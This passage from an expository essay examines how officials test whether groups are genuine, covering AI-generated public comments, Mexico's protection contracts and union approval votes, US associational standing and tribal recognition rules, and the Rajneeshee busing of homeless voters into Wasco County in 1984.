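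Two civil liberties groups, Oakland Privacy and the First Amendment Coalition, opposed the bill. They argued that officials would have to question the people who wrote in to find out whether AI was involved, which might discourage them. They also feared that an agency could dismiss an unwelcome request by declaring that a machine had sent it.

### Confirmation and what it costs genuine commenters

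Asking people to confirm their comments is a more direct way to stop others from using their names without permission. An agency could send each commenter a link and accept the comment only after the commenter clicked it. Like writing to the FCC's commenters, this would work against copied names but not against a campaign that controlled the email addresses. It also wouldn't help someone who approved an AI-written letter without reading it. The South Coast district is considering a secure website for comments and a check that each comes from a human, and the Bay Area district may replace its email system with a website.

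Requiring people to confirm their comments also excludes some genuine ones. If the South Coast district had accepted only comments confirmed in its check, it would have kept two of 172. More people would respond to a link that arrived within minutes of commenting, but some would miss it, distrust it or give up. A strict identity check would also stop Californians from commenting at local government meetings under an alias and without giving an address, as they can now.

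The people most likely to give up on commenting may be those whom online comments were meant to help. Kelly Hickler, a planner quoted in Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, says that online commenting brought in shift workers, carers and people with disabilities, and that fear of data leaks can deter people. She suggests asking for only a little information, such as a ZIP code. That is easy for residents but does little to stop a campaign from using other people's identities, because a campaign that has someone's address also has their ZIP code.

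Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, sees some value in making people work a little to comment, because their effort shows that they care. But requiring effort also favours people with free time. His stronger argument is that staff in a small local government might have 48 hours to find three or four real people among 30,000 automated comments (KALW, *New bill would allow local governments to disregard AI-generated submissions*, 2026). An agency without any check may then end up ignoring everyone.

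An agency that mainly wants to know whether a campaign is fake could check a random sample by phone instead. If 100 randomly chosen people answered and 60 denied sending their comments, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of denials would be about 50 to 70 per cent, which is enough to establish large-scale forgery. Getting 100 answers might take hundreds of calls. An agency could make this easier by requiring any firm that submits comments in bulk to record how and when each person agreed, and to give the agency the records for the people in the sample. Most genuine commenters would not have to do anything extra.

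## Employer-controlled unions in Mexico

A fake group does more damage when only one body may speak for everyone. The emails to the South Coast board may have drowned out genuine residents, but those residents could still write in. In a Mexican workplace, only the union that holds the collective agreement may speak for the workers, and for decades many employers picked that union themselves, so a sham union represented real workers.

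### How a protection contract works

A collective agreement sets pay and conditions for a whole workplace. A protection contract is a collective agreement that an employer signs with a compliant union, without the workers' knowledge, to keep a genuine union out. According to Maquila Solidarity Network (2023), a Canadian labour rights group, the union leader or lawyer who signed the contract received dues deducted from the workers' pay, or sometimes money directly from the employer. Most workers had never seen their agreement, and many did not know they had a union. State and federal governments cooperated because they thought labour peace would attract foreign investment.

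A union leader did not need to prove that he represented the company's workers, according to *Legitimación de Contratos Colectivos de Trabajo*, a labour ministry guide by Encinas Nájera, Martínez Mejía and colleagues (2021). The boards that registered agreements had little reason to ask for proof because employers' organizations and the established unions helped to control them, according to Maquila Solidarity Network's *Legitimacion de los CCT en Mexico* (2021).

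According to ILAW Network (2020), an association of labour lawyers, it was practically impossible to form a genuine union in a workplace once a board had registered a protection contract there. Workers could not lawfully strike for an agreement of their own while another was on file. A rival union had to win control of the existing agreement in a vote run by the same boards. Some agreements also had an exclusion clause that required the employer to dismiss anyone the union expelled, so a worker who campaigned for a rival could lose her job. Mexican law now bans these clauses.

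### The 2019 reform and the approval votes

On 1 May 2019 Mexico reformed its labour law, partly to meet its commitments under the USMCA, a new trade agreement with the United States and Canada. Unions had four years to put every existing collective agreement to a secret ballot of the workers, who had to receive a printed copy of the agreement at least three days before the vote. If most workers rejected an agreement, or the union failed to hold a vote, the agreement would end, but the employer would still have to honour its pay and benefits.

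Under the reform, an agreement lapsed unless workers approved it, whereas previously it had stayed in force until they managed to displace it.

At first nobody knew how many agreements there were. STPS's *100 días para concluir el plazo de legitimación de contratos colectivos* (2023), a labour ministry statement, reports that the boards' records suggested about 550,000, of which about 139,000 remained after officials removed duplicates, inactive files and agreements for temporary work. CFCRL's *Acuerdo por el que se dan a conocer los contratos colectivos* (2023), an order from the new federal labour registry, let unions hold votes as late as 31 July 2023 if they had applied by 1 May. With a few exceptions, such as workplaces on strike, all other unapproved agreements ended on 2 May.

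| Outcome | Agreements |
|---|---|
| Approved by workers | 30,536 |
| Rejected by workers | 663 |
| Lapsed, mostly without a vote | about 108,000 |

The totals for approvals and rejections come from Red de Solidaridad de la Maquila's *Obligaciones patronales después de haber terminado un CCT* (2026), a fact sheet by the same Canadian group. Fisher Phillips' *Update USMCA labor reform in Mexico* reports the registry's figure for agreements that lapsed. The three figures add up to roughly the 139,000 agreements on file. Workers therefore voted on about 31,200 agreements, or 22 per cent, and approved 98 per cent of those. González Montes and Serna (2024), in *El fortalecimiento de la democracia sindical*, cite an official count of 30,529 agreements put to a vote, but that is so close to the number approved that it probably leaves out the rejections.

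Almost all the agreements that ended did so because no union obtained the workers' approval in time, and only 0.6 per cent ended because workers voted against them. Unions that existed mainly on paper may have seen little point in holding a vote. But a lapse does not prove that a union was a sham, since a small genuine union might also have missed the deadline or lacked the money to organize a ballot.

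Approval does not prove that a union was genuine either. The labour ministry once estimated that 85 per cent of agreements were protection contracts. If that was true of the 139,000, about 118,000 were protection contracts, and at least 9,700 of those must have been approved, about a third of all approved agreements. But the ministry made its estimate when it thought there were 530,000 agreements, so the share among those still in use may have been lower.

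The Confederation of Mexican Workers (CTM), a large and business-friendly union confederation, helped produce González Montes and Serna's report. In it, the CTM's leader describes the votes as a chance to confirm the "living democracy" in Mexico's unions. By mid-2023, CTM unions held 2,369 agreements, more than any other confederation. Maquila Solidarity Network thinks a large share of these were probably protection contracts, which the votes had made legitimate.

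The government also credits the votes with raising pay. *Efecto de la legitimación de contratos* (2023), a study by Mexico's minimum wage commission (CONASAMI), compared employers whose workers were on the lists for these votes with similar employers whose workers were not. The first group's pay advantage grew by about 7 percentage points between April 2019 and January 2023. The study controlled for location, sector, size, staff turnover and workers' age and sex, but not for profits or exports. It also did not separate genuine unions from sham ones, so the result is little help in judging whether the unions that won approval had done anything to earn it.

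### The General Motors plant at Silao

General Motors employs about 6,500 people at Silao, in the state of Guanajuato, where it makes pickup trucks. The Miguel Trujillo López union, a CTM affiliate, had held the plant's collective agreement since 2008. It organized the first approval vote, on 20 and 21 April 2021. According to Maquila Solidarity Network's *General Motors Case Summary* (2023), the union destroyed ballots after the first day, the labour authorities suspended the vote, and the labour ministry refused to recognize it on 11 May.

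The next day the US government filed its first complaint under the USMCA's rapid response mechanism, which lets a government act against a single workplace, rather than a whole country, for denying workers the right to organize or bargain. Penalties can include the loss of tariff preferences. This was a serious threat to General Motors because the United States charged a 25 per cent tariff on imported pickups that did not qualify for those preferences. A union that destroyed ballots had little to fear from a US tariff, but the company had a strong reason to want a vote that outsiders would accept.

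The two governments agreed on a new vote, which took place on 17 and 18 August. The labour ministry, Mexico's National Electoral Institute and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, sent observers, according to Maquila Solidarity Network's *GM Silao workers reject protection contract*. Workers rejected the agreement by 3,214 votes to 2,623, according to Solomon's *GM workers in Mexico vote to scrap union contract* (2021). Another 39 ballots were invalid, bringing the total to 5,876.

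IndustriALL's *Workers at General Motors' Silao plant secure historic win* reports that 6,480 workers voted, but the votes it lists add up to 5,876. The larger number is probably the number of workers entitled to vote. If so, turnout was about 91 per cent, and at least 592 of the 604 workers who did not vote would have had to vote for the agreement to change the result.

The August vote ended the agreement without giving the workers a new union. Supporters of an independent union then faced threats and harassment, according to IndustriALL's *Workers at General Motors' Silao plant condemn threats after elections*. In February 2022 the workers chose between four unions. SINTTIA, an independent union that grew out of the campaign against the old agreement, won 4,192 of the 5,389 valid votes, or 78 per cent. By May it had negotiated an 8.5 per cent pay rise.

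The Miguel Trujillo López union received 247 votes, although 2,623 workers had voted to keep its agreement less than six months earlier. Some may have changed their minds once they saw that the union could lose. Others may never have supported it and had voted yes because they feared losing the benefits in the agreement. Either way, votes for the agreement were a poor guide to support for the union that had signed it.

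### The US ban on employer-dominated organizations

Mexico's labour law also forbids employers from promoting or funding workers' organizations in order to control them. The United States has had a similar ban since 1935. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act bars employers from dominating a labour organization, interfering with its formation or administration, or giving it financial or other support.

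Whether an organization breaks this rule depends on how the employer treats it, and a vote by the workers can't make it legal. In 1939 the US Supreme Court upheld an order to disband a committee at the Newport News shipyard in Virginia, although employees had voted by secret ballot to keep it. The court reasoned that a body the company had built and recognized could obstruct the workers' free choice of another. Mexico's approval votes took the opposite approach, letting a union handpicked by an employer keep its agreement if enough workers voted for it.

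Critics of section 8(a)(2) object that it also blocks useful committees. The act counts almost any group as a labour organization if employees take part in it and it deals with the employer over grievances, pay, hours or working conditions, even if it doesn't collect dues, sign agreements or call itself a union. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board, which enforces the act, ordered Electromation, an Indiana manufacturer without a union, to disband several committees of workers and managers. After workers complained about its policies, the company had set up the committees to discuss issues such as absenteeism, smoking and bonuses.

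Under a 2001 decision by the same board, an employer may give a committee authority to decide questions such as safety, because the committee then acts as management instead of dealing with it. But a committee that can only make proposals and discuss them with managers is more likely to be illegal. Most US private-sector workers have no union, so a ban on such committees may leave them with no organized way to negotiate even small changes.

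Supporters of the ban reply that an employer who creates a committee can also choose what it discusses and abolish it, and can set one up to persuade workers that they do not need a union. In 1996 Congress passed the TEAM Act, which would have allowed committees to discuss working conditions as long as they did not negotiate collective agreements or claim to be the workers' exclusive representative. President Bill Clinton vetoed it.

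The TEAM Act's limits would have prevented the worst feature of a protection contract, which is that it legally obstructs a genuine union. An employer could still have used a friendly committee to weaken workers' interest in a genuine union. How strict the ban should be therefore depends partly on whether such committees usually replace a union or give a voice to workers who would otherwise have none. The Mexican evidence can't settle that, because protection contracts gave the employer's chosen union a legal monopoly that an American committee lacks.

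### What a secret ballot can establish

A secret ballot with outside observers can show that real, eligible workers voted and that officials counted their votes correctly. It also prevents an employer from punishing a worker for how she voted, but it does not protect her from threats against all the workers, which don't depend on knowing how any one person voted. Maquila Solidarity Network describes workplaces where managers or the existing union reportedly told workers that the factory would close, or that they would lose all their benefits, if they rejected the agreement. The threat about benefits was false, because the law preserved them, but workers could not easily tell whether the factory would close.

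When workers are under pressure to keep an agreement, a vote against it is stronger evidence than a vote for it. At Silao, workers who rejected the agreement did so despite such pressure. Workers who approve an agreement under similar pressure may like its terms, fear the alternative or have no other union to turn to.

Observers at the polling station also arrived late in the process, and labour officials paid little attention to the weeks beforehand. The unions that held the agreements organized the votes and had a financial interest in winning them. Even on voting day, observers could fail to prevent interference. At a Goodyear tyre factory in San Luis Potosí, the Miguel Trujillo López union stole the ballot box during the vote, according to Maquila Solidarity Network. The authorities ordered a second vote, in which workers rejected the agreement by a large margin.

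Low turnout makes an approval harder to interpret. By January 2023 average turnout was 76 per cent, according to STPS, but Maquila Solidarity Network had earlier found a suspicious number of votes in which more than 40 per cent of workers did not vote. If 60 per cent of workers vote and barely half of them approve, only about 30 per cent of the workforce has supported the agreement. Workers who stay away may be content, indifferent or afraid. Even when the ballot is secret, a supervisor can see who turns up to vote, and so can still keep opponents away.

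Workers at two garment factories owned by the same company reached different results when they voted on their collective agreements. In July 2023 workers at the Nazareno plant rejected theirs by 762 votes to 133. At the Torreón plant, 324 of 891 voters opposed theirs and it passed, according to Maquila Solidarity Network's *Deadline passes for completion of Mexico’s CBA legitimation process*. The same workers' group had supported organizing at both plants. Workers at Torreón complained that the employer had interfered, which might explain the difference, but so might better pay or a more popular union. The vote totals alone cannot show which explanation is right, so an investigator would need to know what managers told workers before the vote and whether the claims of interference were true.

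Before negotiating a first agreement, a union must now show that at least 30 per cent of the workers support it. A majority must then approve the agreement by secret ballot, and workers also vote on later revisions. Unlike the old boards, the federal registry often refuses applications. In 2024 it refused 20,490 of 81,688 applications concerning collective agreements and workplace rules, about a quarter, according to CFCRL's *Cuenta Pública 2024*.

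These checks stop an employer from simply registering another sham, but they do not give workers a genuine union. Mexico News Daily warned that cancelling so many agreements could leave many of Mexico's 4 million unionized workers without representation. Where an agreement has lapsed, a new union must win over nearly a third of the workforce before it can bargain, often while the employer is watching.

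## How US law tests whether a group is real

In the United States, what a group must prove depends on what it is seeking. An association that wants to sue on its members' behalf may need only one member who could have sued individually. A Native American community that wants federal recognition as a tribe must usually document its existence since 1900.

### When an association can sue for its members

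A federal court hears a case only if the person suing has standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court could remedy. An association can rely on its members' injuries even if it has none of its own. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hunt v. Washington State Apple Advertising Commission* (1977), it must meet three conditions:

- Its members, or at least one of them, could have sued on their own.
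- The interests it wants to protect are relevant to its purpose.
- Neither the claim nor the remedy requires individual members to take part.

The last condition usually rules out claims for money, because each member would have to prove a loss. An order striking down a law can help all of them at once.

In *Hunt*, North Carolina had banned state grades from closed containers of apples. Growers in Washington State, which had its own strict grading system, had to blot out the grades at a cost of 5 to 15 cents a container, change how they packed their apples or lose customers. A Washington state agency sued for them, and North Carolina argued that the agency had no members to represent. The court found that the growers had all the "indicia of membership" because they alone elected the agency's 13 commissioners, could serve as commissioners and paid its costs. The court did not think it mattered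 that the payments were compulsory.

Many of Mexico's protection unions would have failed this test, because their members paid dues but did not choose their leaders. But the court used the test to accept a body without formal members, and did not say that ordinary associations had to pass it too.

### Whether members must control the association

That question came up when Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA) sued Harvard and the University of North Carolina for considering race in admissions. Edward Blum, an activist who organizes lawsuits against racial preferences, founded SFFA in 2014. The group claimed no injury of its own and relied on a handful of members, according to Yale Journal on Regulation's *Associational Standing in the Affirmative Action Cases*. When it sued Harvard, it had 47 members, who neither funded nor controlled it. By 2017 it had about 20,000, according to Midpage's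 case summary *Students for Fair Admissions* (2017).

The universities argued that SFFA was not a genuine membership organization because its members had no control over it when it sued. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument in 2023. It held that the "indicia of membership" test applied to a state agency with no members, whereas SFFA was a voluntary organization with identifiable members. Four applicants rejected by the University of North Carolina had stated that they joined voluntarily, supported SFFA's mission and could influence the case. The court said judges need not look further into how an organization operates if it has identified its members and represents them in good faith.

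Courts have good reasons for this restraint. Many respectable charities give their members no vote, and a defendant could delay any case by demanding to inspect the association's internal elections. Members who dislike a lawsuit can also resign, but that is a weak check on a founder who needs only one suitable member and can recruit another.

An association gains little in court by padding its membership list, because one rejected applicant gives it the same standing as 20,000 supporters. A cheater would do better to invent an injury, though the other side can challenge that with evidence.

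### Whether injured members must be named

The other side may need to know who the injured member is to challenge the evidence. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups challenged rules that let the US Forest Service skip public notice and appeals for some small projects, including timber sales. One of the groups, the Sierra Club, had more than 700,000 members, and four justices thought the rules would very likely affect some of them. The other five refused to infer an injury from probability. The ruling requires groups to "identify members who have suffered the requisite harm", as quoted in Mondaq's *Second Circuit Rules That Associational Standing for a Preliminary Injunction Requires Identifying*.

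Lower courts disagree about whether "identify" means "name". Do No Harm, a group that opposes racial preferences in medicine, sued Pfizer over a fellowship that it said excluded white and Asian-American applicants. It relied on two members it called Member A and Member B. A trial judge dismissed the case in December 2022, and in March 2024 a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, agreed that the group had to name at least one injured member. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, reports that the court based this requirement on the Supreme Court's refusal to infer injuries from probability.

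Judge Richard Wesley disagreed in a separate opinion in the Second Circuit's 2024 ruling. He argued that Pfizer was accused of discriminating by race, and that a person's name does not show whether she was injured. According to Midpage's *Do No Harm v. Pfizer*, he added that the Supreme Court had let SFFA sue without giving its members' real names. He acknowledged that at least one other appeals court reads *Summers* as requiring names.

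In January 2025 the Second Circuit withdrew its opinion in *Do No Harm v. Pfizer Inc.* and issued a new one. Spiro and Harwood (2025), in *A More Lenient Standing Analysis for Organizational Plaintiffs*, explain that an association may have too little evidence of standing to obtain an early injunction but enough to continue its case. Midpage's case summary, *Do No Harm v. Pfizer* (2025), lists an earlier decision that associations need not name members in their initial complaint. On the day the court issued the new opinion, Do No Harm filed a *Plaintiff's Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) telling a Mississippi court that another defendant had been relying on the withdrawn opinion.

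Wesley is right that a name does not prove an injury, but without the name the defendant may be unable to check whether Member A exists or meant to apply. A judge could solve much of this problem by ordering the association to give the name in confidence to the court and the defendant's lawyers.

### Why a genuine group may hide its members

Confidential disclosure doesn't help when members fear the party asking for their names. In 1956 Alabama tried to expel the NAACP, a civil rights organization, and a state court ordered it to hand over the names and addresses of its Alabama members. The NAACP gave the state its officers' names and the number of members but refused to provide the list. The court fined it $100,000.

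In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the NAACP. Members whose names had previously become public had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, so forcing the group to disclose its members' names would deter people from joining. The court also let the NAACP assert its members' rights, because any member who came forward to defend her anonymity would lose it.

This protection has limits. The court said its 1928 decision upholding a New York law that required the Ku Klux Klan to disclose its members was different because of the Klan's violence. The strength of the evidence also matters. The NAACP could point to actual reprisals, whereas *Amicus Brief* (Shapiro, 2024) reports that Do No Harm's members feared reprisals from other students, professors and future employers.

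A group that keeps its membership list secret is harder to verify. Alabama had to rely on the NAACP's own count of its members, and a sham organization could supply a number just as easily. Anonymous online credentials are one attempt to solve this problem by showing that a member is a distinct person without revealing her name.

### What the injury requirement filters out

Courts can reject an association's lawsuit without deciding whether the association is genuine. The Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, an umbrella group for medical organizations opposed to abortion, incorporated in Amarillo, Texas, in August 2022. Three months later it sued there to restrict the abortion drug mifepristone. Critics accused it of choosing the city to get a sympathetic judge.

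In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously dismissed the challenge without examining the Alliance's origins. The doctors and associations behind the suit neither prescribed nor used the drug, and the court found their predictions of harm too speculative. The associations also said they had spent money studying the drug and campaigning against the government's rules, but the court held that an organization can't create standing by spending money to oppose a policy.

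Whether a group was founded last month or a century ago, its ability to sue therefore depends on having at least one member with a suitable injury. This rule makes sense if the court's job is to settle real disputes, but it does little to show whether the group speaks for anyone beyond the injured member.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but doubted that the Constitution allows associational standing at all. He objected that an association can sue over an injury to someone who is not a party to the case, and that the remedy may extend well beyond that person. If the court adopted his view, injured people would have to sue for themselves. Founding an association for a lawsuit would be less useful, but people with reason to hide would face more pressure to come forward.

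### The criteria for recognizing a tribe

Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Recognition of Tribes* (2026) counts 575 federally recognized tribes. Recognized tribes have powers of self-government and qualify for federal programmes in areas such as health, housing and education. They may also be able to place land in federal trust and open casinos there.

These benefits give people a reason to invent tribes. The government refused to recognize the Kaweah Indian Nation in 1985. In 2008 a federal jury in Kansas convicted the group's leader, Malcolm Webber, over the sale of memberships to immigrants who were falsely promised legal status.

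The Department of the Interior handles applications under regulations known as Part 83. According to eCFR's *Procedures for Federal Acknowledgment of Indian Tribes* (2015), a group must normally meet seven criteria:

1. Identification: sources have identified it as an American Indian entity since 1900.
2. Community: its members have formed a distinct community since 1900.
3. Political authority: it has influenced its members or made decisions for them, as an autonomous entity, since 1900.
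4. Governing document: it provides its constitution or a written account of how it governs itself and who can join.
5. Descent: its members descend from a historical tribe, or from several that combined.
6. Unique membership: most of its members do not belong to a recognized tribe.
7. Termination: Congress has not ended or forbidden a federal relationship with it.

The regulations also bar recently formed groups, unless the group is an existing community that has formalized itself. SFFA and the Alliance would fail that test. Together, the criteria for community and political authority require something close to a group agent with a long history, so shared ancestry is not enough.

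Petitioners can use many kinds of evidence, including marriages between members, shared work and religious ceremonies. Quarrels over the group's goals also count as evidence of political life. This rule is sensible because people who invent a group have little reason to invent its disputes, and forging decades of them would be hard. The department requires a reasonable likelihood that the facts are true, not conclusive proof, and accepts fluctuations in a tribe's activity.

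A petitioner must submit every known member's full name, date of birth and address, and each member must have agreed to be listed. The department keeps legally protected details from the public. It needs the list to decide questions of descent and membership, a reason Alabama did not have in 1956. Still, a community that distrusts the government cannot apply without handing over its members' names.

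Even these criteria do little to detect outside control. The regulations define "autonomous" as independent of any other Indian governing entity, which doesn't rule out control by a casino investor. Donald Trump, then a casino owner, helped finance the Paucatuck Eastern Pequots' bid for recognition in Connecticut. His money did not make the community fake. Genealogists and historians are expensive, and a genuine tribe may need a backer to pay them, so a group's sources of funding are a poor test of whether it is real.

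### How many petitions succeed

The Congressional Research Service reports that the department has approved 18 petitions since 1980 and denied 34. Six of the denied petitions failed only one criterion. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Petitions Resolved* gives the same totals, but its denials include Montana's Little Shell Tribe where the Research Service's include Washington's Duwamish. The most recent approval was of Virginia's Pamunkey Indian Tribe in 2015.

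PolicyRisk, a policy website, estimates that the process can take 10 to 30 years or more. The estimate is rough but fits some known cases. The Shinnecock Indian Nation of New York applied in 1978 and won recognition in 2010. The deadlines in the current regulations add up to only about two and a half years, even for a petition that others oppose. But those deadlines are paused whenever the department is waiting for the petitioner, and petitions are normally placed in a queue before review begins.

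Since 2015 the department has checked the last four criteria first, so that it can reject weak petitions without studying a century of community life. Arizon (2026), in *Fernandeño Tataviam Completes First Phase Toward Achieving Federal Acknowledgement*, reports that a Californian group passed this stage in November 2026, after its leaders had sought recognition for more than 150 years. The group must still prove that it meets the first three criteria.

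### How demands for records exclude dispersed groups

A community's records depend partly on how officials treated it. Virginia's Racial Integrity Act of 1924 allowed only "colored" and "white" as racial categories in official records, which later made it hard for Native groups to prove that they had continued to exist. Many groups in California lack the ratified treaties and reservations that would have produced records.

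The Chinook, from the lower Columbia River, faced a similar difficulty. Their leaders signed treaties in the 1850s that the United States never ratified. In 1970 a federal commission found they were owed more compensation for their land, and in 2001 the government recognized them as a tribe. It reversed that decision 18 months later, after the neighbouring Quinault Indian Nation appealed, because the Chinook had not shown a "substantially continuous tribal existence". KNKX's *Supreme Court denies Chinook petition for federal recognition* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear their case, and that they now hope Congress will recognize them.

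In the 1950s and 1960s, Congress ended the recognition of about 109 tribes to absorb their members into the general population. The seventh criterion bars such groups from applying, however well they can document their history, and only Congress can restore their recognition.

A community that survived without leaving good records meets the purpose of the continuity rule, but it needs more flexible standards of evidence to show this. A community that stopped functioning and later regrouped has a gap in its history, and the government must decide whether to hold that gap against people whose community it helped break up.

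Defenders of the rule can reply that without it, any set of people with a common ancestor could found a tribe today. The regulations also make the rule somewhat easier to meet. Officials must allow for periods with few records, and the placement of a community's children in Indian boarding schools counts as evidence that the community existed. Since 2015, petitioners have had to show community and political authority from 1900 onward, rather than from 1789 or first sustained contact with outsiders.

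### A second chance for rejected groups

From 1994 the Interior Department banned groups it had rejected from applying again for recognition as tribes. In 2020 two federal courts found its reasons for keeping the ban arbitrary, in cases brought by the Chinook and Michigan's Burt Lake Band. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Federal Acknowledgment of American Indian Tribes* (2025) created a limited exception. A group can reapply if it plausibly alleges that new evidence, or changes to the regulations, would reverse the earlier decision. Groups rejected before 14 February 2025 have until 14 February 2030 to ask for permission to reapply.

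New evidence will probably matter more, because the department has said that its 2015 changes would not alter any earlier denial. The Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Re-Petition Requests* lists three groups that had asked to reapply by early 2026: the Miami Nation of Indiana, the Burt Lake Band and Connecticut's Schaghticoke Tribal Nation. In May, Owens (2026) reported in *Connecticut Challenges Tribal Recognition Repetitioning Rule* that Connecticut had asked a federal court to block the department from accepting such requests.

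A 2014 proposal, later abandoned, would have given opponents more power. To petition again, a rejected group would have needed written consent from anyone who had taken part in an earlier appeal or reconsideration of its case. The department later identified 11 affected groups, including the Chinook, who would have needed the Quinault's permission. Neighbours may have useful evidence about whether a tribe is real, but they may also be competing with it for land, money or influence, which is a reason to hear them without giving them a veto.

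### Two ways to be wrong

An official deciding whether a group is real can err by admitting a sham or by refusing a genuine group. Demanding more proof makes it less likely that a sham is admitted but more likely that a genuine group is refused, so the right standard depends on how harmful each error would be. If admitting a sham is three times as harmful as refusing a genuine group, the official should recognize a group only when the probability that it is genuine exceeds 75 per cent. If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50 per cent.

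The consequences of a mistake help to justify a lenient test for associations. A sham association that gets into court must still win its case, and the judge can dismiss the case later if the injured member turns out not to exist. Refusing a genuine association might leave its members with no safe way to sue. Wrongly recognizing a tribe is harder to correct, because only Congress can end recognition once it is final. But wrongly refusing a tribe can deny a community self-government and federal services for generations.

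Nobody knows how often the department makes either error, because there is no independent list of genuine tribes to compare with its decisions. Congress recognized the Little Shell Tribe in 2019 after the department had denied its petition. That suggests the denial was a mistake but does not prove it, since Congress does not have to apply the seven criteria and may act for political reasons.

Stricter standards may also exclude a genuine community that the state never kept records of, however much it spends, while a sham with rich backers can hire experts to build its case. If the department rejects such a community, the 2025 rule lets it ask once to reapply with more evidence. It can't use the process again if the department refuses that request or rejects the second application.

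## People brought to Oregon to outvote a county, 1984

A US citizen can join a county's electorate within weeks of moving there, whereas a tribe that wants federal recognition must usually show more than a century of community life. In Oregon, followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh took advantage of the voting rule twice. In 1982 they became the majority in the small town of Antelope, and in 1984 their leaders brought thousands of homeless people into Wasco County shortly before an election. This was packing, because the people were real and physically there.

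### The fight over land and the town of Antelope

The followers arrived in 1981 and bought the Big Muddy Ranch, which covered 64,000 acres according to the Oregon Secretary of State. Willamette Week's *In 1984 the Rajneeshees Bused 3000 Homeless People* (2018) describes the town they built there, Rajneeshpuram, which had its own fire department, airstrip and restaurants. But the ranch was farmland, and according to the Oregon Encyclopedia, building what amounted to a new city on it broke the state's land-use laws.

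The commune tried to solve this problem by incorporating the ranch as a city. That would bring in state tax money and free the ranch from restrictive land-use rules, according to Pacific University's *Battle over Incorporation*. 1000 Friends of Oregon, a group that helped enforce those rules, fought the plan in court. Oregon's attorney general argued that the city was illegal because it was closed to people outside the faith.

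Antelope, 18 miles from the ranch, was already a city. It had 40 residents, according to Howser (1982), and followers were buying lots and moving in. The established residents feared losing control of the council and the school, so they called a vote for 15 April 1982 on disincorporation, which would have abolished the city and given its land-use and taxing powers to the county. At the time, Oregon let people register until election day, and the ranch had 174 registered voters who could move into town before the vote.

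Antelope's residents tried to abolish their city to keep the commune from taking it over, but the newcomers could vote too, and their votes defeated the proposal. The new majority took control of the council and renamed the town Rajneesh. In The New Republic's *Antelope's Last Stand*, a council member predicts that soon nobody will live there "unless you wear red clothes", as the followers did. By September 1984, police counted 90 to 100 residents who belonged to the commune and 8 to 12 who did not.

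### The plan for Wasco County

According to Pacific University's *Takeovers, Poisonings and the 1984 Election*, opponents had blocked the ranch's incorporation by late 1983, and the commune turned to the Wasco County Court, the county's three-member governing body. Two allies on the court would have given the commune a majority.

In August 1984, canvassers in a car registered at the ranch collected signatures to put two candidates on the ballot. The New Republic's *Bhagwan's Biggest Gamble* describes how the county clerk rejected both petitions. One had too few valid signatures. The other had enough, but its candidate had registered to vote in two places under two names.

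In September the commune launched Share-A-Home, which it called charity. The programme offered homeless people across the United States a free bus ride, room and board with no work required, and a free ticket home if they did not settle in. According to a state police log, *Rajneeshpuram* (1984), the commune's representatives described a programme to teach people a trade and denied that they wanted votes. Two days later a federal mediator told officials that the commune planned to bring in 7,000 people by January and thought it could take over the county.

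The county had about 12,000 registered voters, according to the log. About 400 recruits had arrived by 11 September, and their number may have peaked at around 3,500 in mid-October. The commune submitted more than 3,000 registration cards. If officials had accepted 3,000 new voters, each existing vote would have been diluted from 1/12,000 of the total to 1/15,000.

The 3,000 recruits would not have guaranteed victory. Even if all of the commune's established residents, about 1,700 people, could vote and all the recruits voted with them, they would have had 4,700 votes against a possible 10,300. In a two-way race, they would have won only if fewer than about 46 per cent of the other voters turned out. Commune leaders also tried to reduce that turnout by contaminating restaurant salad bars in The Dalles, the county seat, with salmonella, which made 751 people ill.

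The busing reportedly cost more than $1 million, or roughly $300 for each person there at the peak. A fake comment in the FCC campaign cost about 50 cents. Real recruits need transport, beds and meals, but an organizer could avoid most of that expense by using copies of a digital mind as the added voters.

The commune's opponents also planned to register outsiders to vote in the county. Joanne Boies, a leader of a group based outside the county, wanted several thousand people from around Oregon to register there, according to the Associated Press' *Rajneesh foes sustain efforts* (1984). State officials warned that this was illegal. In *Letter to Norma Paulus alleging unfair voting practices at Rajneeshpuram* (1984), Sangeet, writing on behalf of the commune, asked the state to enforce the law against fraudulent registration by the commune's opponents.

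### Hearings in place of ordinary registration

On 10 October the county clerk, Sue Proffitt, halted ordinary registration because she thought fraud was probable. Two days later Oregon's secretary of state, Norma Paulus, announced that she would hire 50 lawyers to examine applications. Everyone who tried to register between 10 October and the election on 6 November would have a hearing. The hearing officers would make recommendations, and the clerk would decide.

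Applicants had to be adult citizens who had lived in Oregon for 20 days before the election and intended to remain in the county. Paulus said that the courts had not explained clearly enough how to judge that intention, so her office had chosen its own criteria: where applicants lived, where they worked and whether they had been involved in the community. Berns (1984) reported in *Wasco voter registration scrutinized* that Paulus would welcome a legal challenge.

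The same rules applied to both sides. Of the first 174 people notified of a hearing, 19 lived at Rajneeshpuram. Many of the other 155 may have been opponents from elsewhere in Oregon, but anyone who had just moved to the county for a job would also have needed a hearing.

About 200 people attended the first hearing, on 23 October, and officials accepted 14 of them. Most applicants may have been ineligible, or the test may have been too strict. It is hard to tell which without knowing how many came from the commune and what they said about their plans. Nobody from the commune appeared at the second hearing, on 1 November.

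The commune had already stopped bringing people in, and its only declared candidate for the county court had withdrawn. On election day 249 residents of Rajneeshpuram voted, but almost none of them voted in the county, state or federal contests. By the end of the year nearly all the recruits had left. There appears to be no published ruling on whether the hearings were lawful.

The commune would probably have lost even without them. Archives West's *Rajneesh Legal Services Corporation records* reports a record turnout of 92 per cent. At that rate, the 10,300 other voters would have cast about 9,500 votes, twice the commune's maximum. The threat of a takeover presumably drove some of these voters to the polls, so a quieter plan might have faced fewer voters.

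### Why a long residency period was not an option

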